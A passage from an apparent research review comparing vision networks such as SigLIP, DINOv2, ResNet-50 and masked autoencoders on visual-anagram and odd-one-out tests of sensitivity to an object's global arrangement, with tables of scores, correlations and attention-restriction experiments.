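| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 56 | 77.8% | 75.0% |

(The ImageNet accuracy for ResNet-50 is the one that Geirhos and colleagues report.)

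SigLIP is a 2023 family of networks trained on images paired with captions. Its ViT-B/16 is about as accurate on ImageNet as the ViT-B/16 trained with labels, but it gets more than three times as many anagram pairs right. This difference of 39 pairs is far too large to be sampling error, unlike the five-pair difference between ResNet-50 and the label-trained transformer. The highest-scoring networks, DINOv2, SigLIP and EVA-CLIP, are all transformers that learned without labels or from captions.

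People saw each image for 750 milliseconds, then saw visual noise, and then chose one of nine icons. Doshi and colleagues plot the human score as a reference line without stating the number, and say the best networks approach it. They call the human experiment small and its result an approximate baseline.

SigLIP and the label-trained transformer share an architecture, but not their training images, training task or readout. SigLIP was trained on a far larger and more varied collection than ImageNet, probably with many paintings and drawings. Doshi and colleagues classified images with SigLIP by comparing them with text descriptions of the nine animals. For the networks with an ImageNet readout, they scored each animal by its highest-scoring ImageNet class. Eleven classes count as lizard and only three as bunny, which favors "lizard" when no class scores clearly highest. These differences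 make it hard to say what produced SigLIP's advantage, but they don't cast doubt on the advantage itself.

### Higher shape bias without a higher score

Three methods that raise shape bias hardly changed the anagram score. They were training on stylized images, adversarial training, and a sparsity rule that passes on only the strongest activations in each layer. The moderate correlation across all the networks (0.64) means that shape bias and the anagram score each account for about 41% of the variance in the other. The shape bias here is an adjusted one,

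adjusted shape bias = √(shape bias × shape match),

which gives a low value to a network that matches few shapes, even if it matches even fewer textures.

This agrees with an earlier measurement of activations rather than decisions. *Configural-Shape Representation in Deep Neural Networks* (Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez, 2024) compared a network's activations for a photograph with its activations for altered versions of it. The paper's index is the similarity that remains after shifting, rotating or rescaling the image, minus the similarity that remains after scrambling its tiles. A representation that kept only an object's shape would score near 1, because moving or resizing an object preserves its shape and scrambling destroys it.

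| Method | Change in shape bias | Change in the index |
|---|---|---|
| Stylized training, ResNet-50 | 21.4% to 81.4% | 0.242 to 0.250 |
| Adversarial training, ResNet-50 | +51.1 points | +0.08 |
| Diffusion-guided training, AlexNet | +38.2 points | +0.045 |
| Sparse activations | +46.8 points | −0.05 |

Across 92 networks, the index's correlation with shape bias was 0.63, almost the same as the anagram score's. The index penalises a network for responding to an object's orientation, and scrambling changes activations partly by creating false edges. The anagrams have different weaknesses, yet both measures suggest that stylized training produces networks that ignore texture without becoming much more sensitive to arrangement.

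### Representation and decision on the same images

In the cue-conflict experiments, the probe and the readout had learned from different images. Anagrams allow part of the comparison between representation and decision without a probe. If a network represented both images of a pair identically, any readout would give them the same answer, and the network would fail that pair. Each pair it gets right therefore shows that its representation encodes something about the arrangement and that its readout uses it.

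Failure is ambiguous, because the representation may lack the information or the readout may ignore it. To investigate, Doshi and colleagues compared the activations for three kinds of image pair, with 60 pairs of each kind:

| Pair | Pieces | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Anagram | Same | Different |
| Control | Different | Different |
| Same animal | Different | Same |

Similarity at each layer is the cosine of the angle between two images' activations. In EVA-CLIP G/14, which also scored 77.8%, images with the same pieces were the most similar in early layers. Just past the middle of the network, images of the same animal became more similar than images of different animals. By the final layers, sharing pieces made no difference, and images of the same animal were the most similar.

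ResNet-50 showed no such transition. Images with the same pieces remained the most similar through the final layer, where images of the same animal were only slightly more similar than images of different animals.

Two differences summarize this for every network:

piece influence = similarity of anagram pairs − similarity of control pairs

category influence = similarity of same-animal pairs − similarity of different-animal pairs.

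At the penultimate layer, the anagram score had a correlation of 0.83 with category influence and −0.57 with piece influence. The link with category influence is partly built in, since a readout can name animals more easily when images of the same animal lie close together. Still, the link shows that differences in score do not come only from the readouts. The correlations were even stronger among the DINOv2 networks, which learned without labels (0.94 and −0.86), but the study included only eight of them.

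The analysis still cannot show that ResNet-50 lacks information about arrangement. Similarity measures what is prominent in the activations, so it can miss other information. In AlexNet, for example, a probe could decode an image's shape even though the image's nearest neighbours rarely shared that shape. A direct test would be to freeze ResNet-50, train a new readout on some of the 1,440 pairs, and test it on the others. If the new readout succeeded without using the joints between pieces, ResNet-50's low score would be due largely to its original readout.

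### Where attention brings distant pieces together

In a vision transformer, information passes between image patches only through attention, so researchers can restrict attention and see what fails. DINOv2-B/14 divides an image into a 16 × 16 grid of patches, and an extra class token collects information from all of them for the readout. Doshi and colleagues restricted attention in one layer, or block, at a time, letting each patch attend either only to patches within one or two steps or only to patches beyond that distance. The class token could always attend to everything.

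Restricting each patch's attention to its neighbours changed the class token substantially and lowered the anagram score, most of all in the middle blocks. Restricting attention to distant patches changed little. The label-trained ViT-B/16 depended less on long-range attention. Doshi and colleagues conclude that interactions beyond two patches are necessary and sufficient for the class token and the score.

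The evidence that long-range attention is necessary is good. But at most 13 of the 256 patches lie within two steps of a given patch, so the first condition, which blocks attention beyond two steps, removes about 95% of the connections, and the second, which blocks attention within two steps, removes about 5%. The second condition would probably have done less damage whatever distances it blocked. It also doesn't show that long-range attention is sufficient, because it left short-range attention intact in all the other blocks. Many of the connections beyond two steps link parts of the same anagram piece, because each piece is at least four patches wide.

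A stricter test on four sizes of DINOv2 prevented long-range attention either in all blocks up to a certain point or in all blocks after it. The final class token changed most when the affected blocks included the middle of the network. This agrees with the finding that category similarity emerged in the middle layers of EVA-CLIP, a different network tested with a different method.

Attention alone does not depend on where patches are, so a transformer needs a code for position. The standard ViT-B/16 adds a learned code for each location. A relative code instead represents the offset between two patches. Rotary embedding does this by rotating each patch's features by an angle that depends on the patch's position.

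| Position code, ViT-B/16 trained with labels | Pairs correct, of 72 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Learned code for each location | 17 | 23.6% |
| Relative | 28 | 38.9% |
| Rotary | 37 | 51.4% |
| Mixed rotary | 35 | 48.6% |
| Mixed rotary and learned | 38 | 52.8% |

The rotary versions scored more than twice as high as the standard network and differed from one another by at most three pairs. Doshi and colleagues attribute high scores mainly to training tasks in which a network's representation of a small crop must match its representation of the whole image, or a caption. The results for position codes complicate this explanation, because these transformers all learned from labels and some came within seven pairs of DINOv2-B/14. If their training was otherwise the same, the way a network represents position also matters a great deal.

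In a 2026 conference abstract, Doshi and colleagues reported that high-scoring networks preserve the geometry of patch positions into deeper layers, and that long-range attention adds context to the content of each patch. The score collapsed when they removed that context in the middle blocks.

### Joints between the pieces

The two images contain identical pieces, but the pieces have different neighbours, so the contours that cross the joints differ. A network could in principle name the animal from these contours without using the overall arrangement. Doshi and colleagues call this "border hacking" and use the BagNets' low scores as evidence against it. About three quarters of BagNet-33's windows cross a joint, yet it got only four pairs right. Guessing would get at least four right about one time in 80, so the joints may give a little information at this scale, but not much.

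But BagNet-33 is a limited control because it uses windows only 33 pixels wide. Two neighbouring pieces might form an elephant's trunk, which a network could recognise with a window of up to 128 pixels, without using the whole animal. BagNets also perform badly on images that don't look like photographs, so the black paint may explain some of their failures. The score is therefore stronger evidence that a network doesn't rely on separate pieces or very small fragments than that it uses the whole object.

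Cropping may also leave the two images with slightly different pieces. Doshi and colleagues describe cropping each image to its central 224 pixels. If they did not shrink it first, the crop removes 16 pixels from each side, and a piece cut off at the border in one arrangement may be complete in the other. The BagNet scores suggest that networks gain little information from this difference.

The images are limited to nine animals in one painted style, and objects that people recognise by a single part, such as hammers, might give different results. Diffusion models also have trouble making anagrams. According to *Diffusion Based Visual Anagram as Multi Task Learning* (2025), one concept can overpower the other, or both can appear as separate objects in the same picture, such as a rabbit beside a violin. Either fault would make some pairs hard for reasons other than arrangement. The human score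 helps detect such pairs, since people would fail on them too.

Networks with high anagram scores also did well on other tests, more consistently than networks with high shape bias.

| Test | Correlation with anagram score | Correlation with shape bias |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on noisy images | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Reliance on the object over its background | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| Dependence on phase, which fixes where edges lie | 0.73 | 0.52 |
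| Range of spatial frequencies used in recognition | 0.83 | 0.55 |

These correlations don't show that sensitivity to arrangement causes the other abilities, since better training could improve all of them at once.

### An earlier test with three images

Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Does Resistance to Style-Transfer Equal Global Shape Bias?*, had already tested whether shape-biased networks detect a change of arrangement. They made two disrupted versions of each of 2,400 ImageNet photographs with Gatys and colleagues' texture synthesis, which keeps local features but loses the overall layout. The task was to pick the photograph as the odd one out of the three images.

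The researchers determined a network's choice from its final-layer activations alone. For each of the three images, they averaged the cosine distances between its activations and those of the other two, and counted the image with the largest average as the network's choice. Suppose the photograph is at distances of 0.5 and 0.6 from the two disrupted images, which are 0.2 apart. The averages are 0.55 for the photograph and 0.35 and 0.4 for the others, so the network picks the photograph. Random choice would pick it 33.3% of the time.

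The 32 participants saw the three images for 800 milliseconds and had two seconds in all to answer. Every tenth trial was followed by a catch trial that showed two mirrored copies of a photograph and one disrupted image, so that people could not succeed by always looking for the photograph. Participants answered correctly on 85.5% of the 16,800 trials.

| Network | Odd one out | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|
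| ResNet-50 | 69.4% | 21.4% |
| ViT-S, trained with labels | 70.9% | 37.7% |
| ViT-B, trained with labels | 54.8% | 43.1% |
| ViT-L, trained with labels | 68.5% | 53.8% |
| ViT-B, DINO | 74.9% | No readout |
| ViT-B, masked autoencoder | 93.7% | No readout |

A ResNet-50 trained only on stylized images had the highest shape bias of the networks compared, but it picked the photograph 52.6% of the time, well below the ordinary ResNet-50's rate. DINO, the 2021 predecessor of DINOv2, and masked autoencoders both learn without labels. A masked autoencoder hides most of an image's patches and learns to reconstruct them.

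To see why the transformers differed, Wen and colleagues trained a small network to predict each patch's location from the patch's activations. Prediction became harder in deeper layers, and much more so in the label-trained transformer than in the masked autoencoder. Supervised training therefore seems to make the transformer discard position information that its early layers contain, which agrees with the 2026 finding about networks that score high on anagrams.

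Wen and colleagues also trained ResNet-50s with 1,000 extra classes, one for the disrupted versions of each ImageNet class.

| Training | ImageNet, top-1 | Stylized images, top-1 | Odd one out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1% | 26.1% | 69.4% |
| Stylized images added | 78.1% | 52.2% | 73.3% |
| Disrupted classes added | 77.7% | 24.9% | 98.6% |
| Both | 77.8% | 52.2% | 98.7% |

They conclude that resisting a change of texture and noticing a change of structure are separate abilities, which training can combine. The second ability may be narrower than this suggests, because the network with disrupted classes may have learned to detect the marks of texture synthesis instead of recognising objects by their global shape. Stylized images keep that shape, so a network that had learned to use it should have improved on them, but this one did not.

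The test itself has the same weakness. The two disrupted images have different layouts, because each started from different random noise, but both are synthetic, so a network could pick out the photograph just because it looks natural. That might also be how the masked autoencoder beat people.

### Masked autoencoders on the two tests

The two tests lead to different conclusions about masked autoencoders. These models did best in Wen and colleagues' comparison, but Doshi and colleagues think the models' training task is not enough by itself to produce the mid-network shift from pieces to whole animals.

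Both results could be right, because the odd-one-out test requires only that the network represent the photograph differently from the other images, while the anagram test also requires it to name the animal. An autoencoder must track where the visible patches are to fill in a missing one, but this task doesn't require it to represent two wolves similarly. Its activations could therefore encode arrangement well while a readout trained on photographs makes little use of that information.

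Later work supports the first half of this explanation. *From Local Cues to Global Percepts* (2025) describes a follow-up test that alters global spatial relations but preserves local texture. Masked autoencoders and CLIP did better on it than networks trained on labels, and some networks did better than people. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, also became sensitive to global structure when trained to fill in masked patches, so this sensitivity does not require a transformer.

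*Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World* (2026) examined an autoencoder's reconstructions of partly hidden figures. Some of the figures, such as crosses and lobed circles, are ambiguous because continuing the nearest contours predicts a different missing part than the symmetry of the whole figure does. The autoencoder's completions depended on spatial relations even when the local evidence stayed the same. Based on further training with images of broken-up objects, the paper suggests that globally organised completion depends on coherent structure in the training images. The experiment shows that the network uses arrangement to reconstruct missing parts of a picture, which is a different task from classification.
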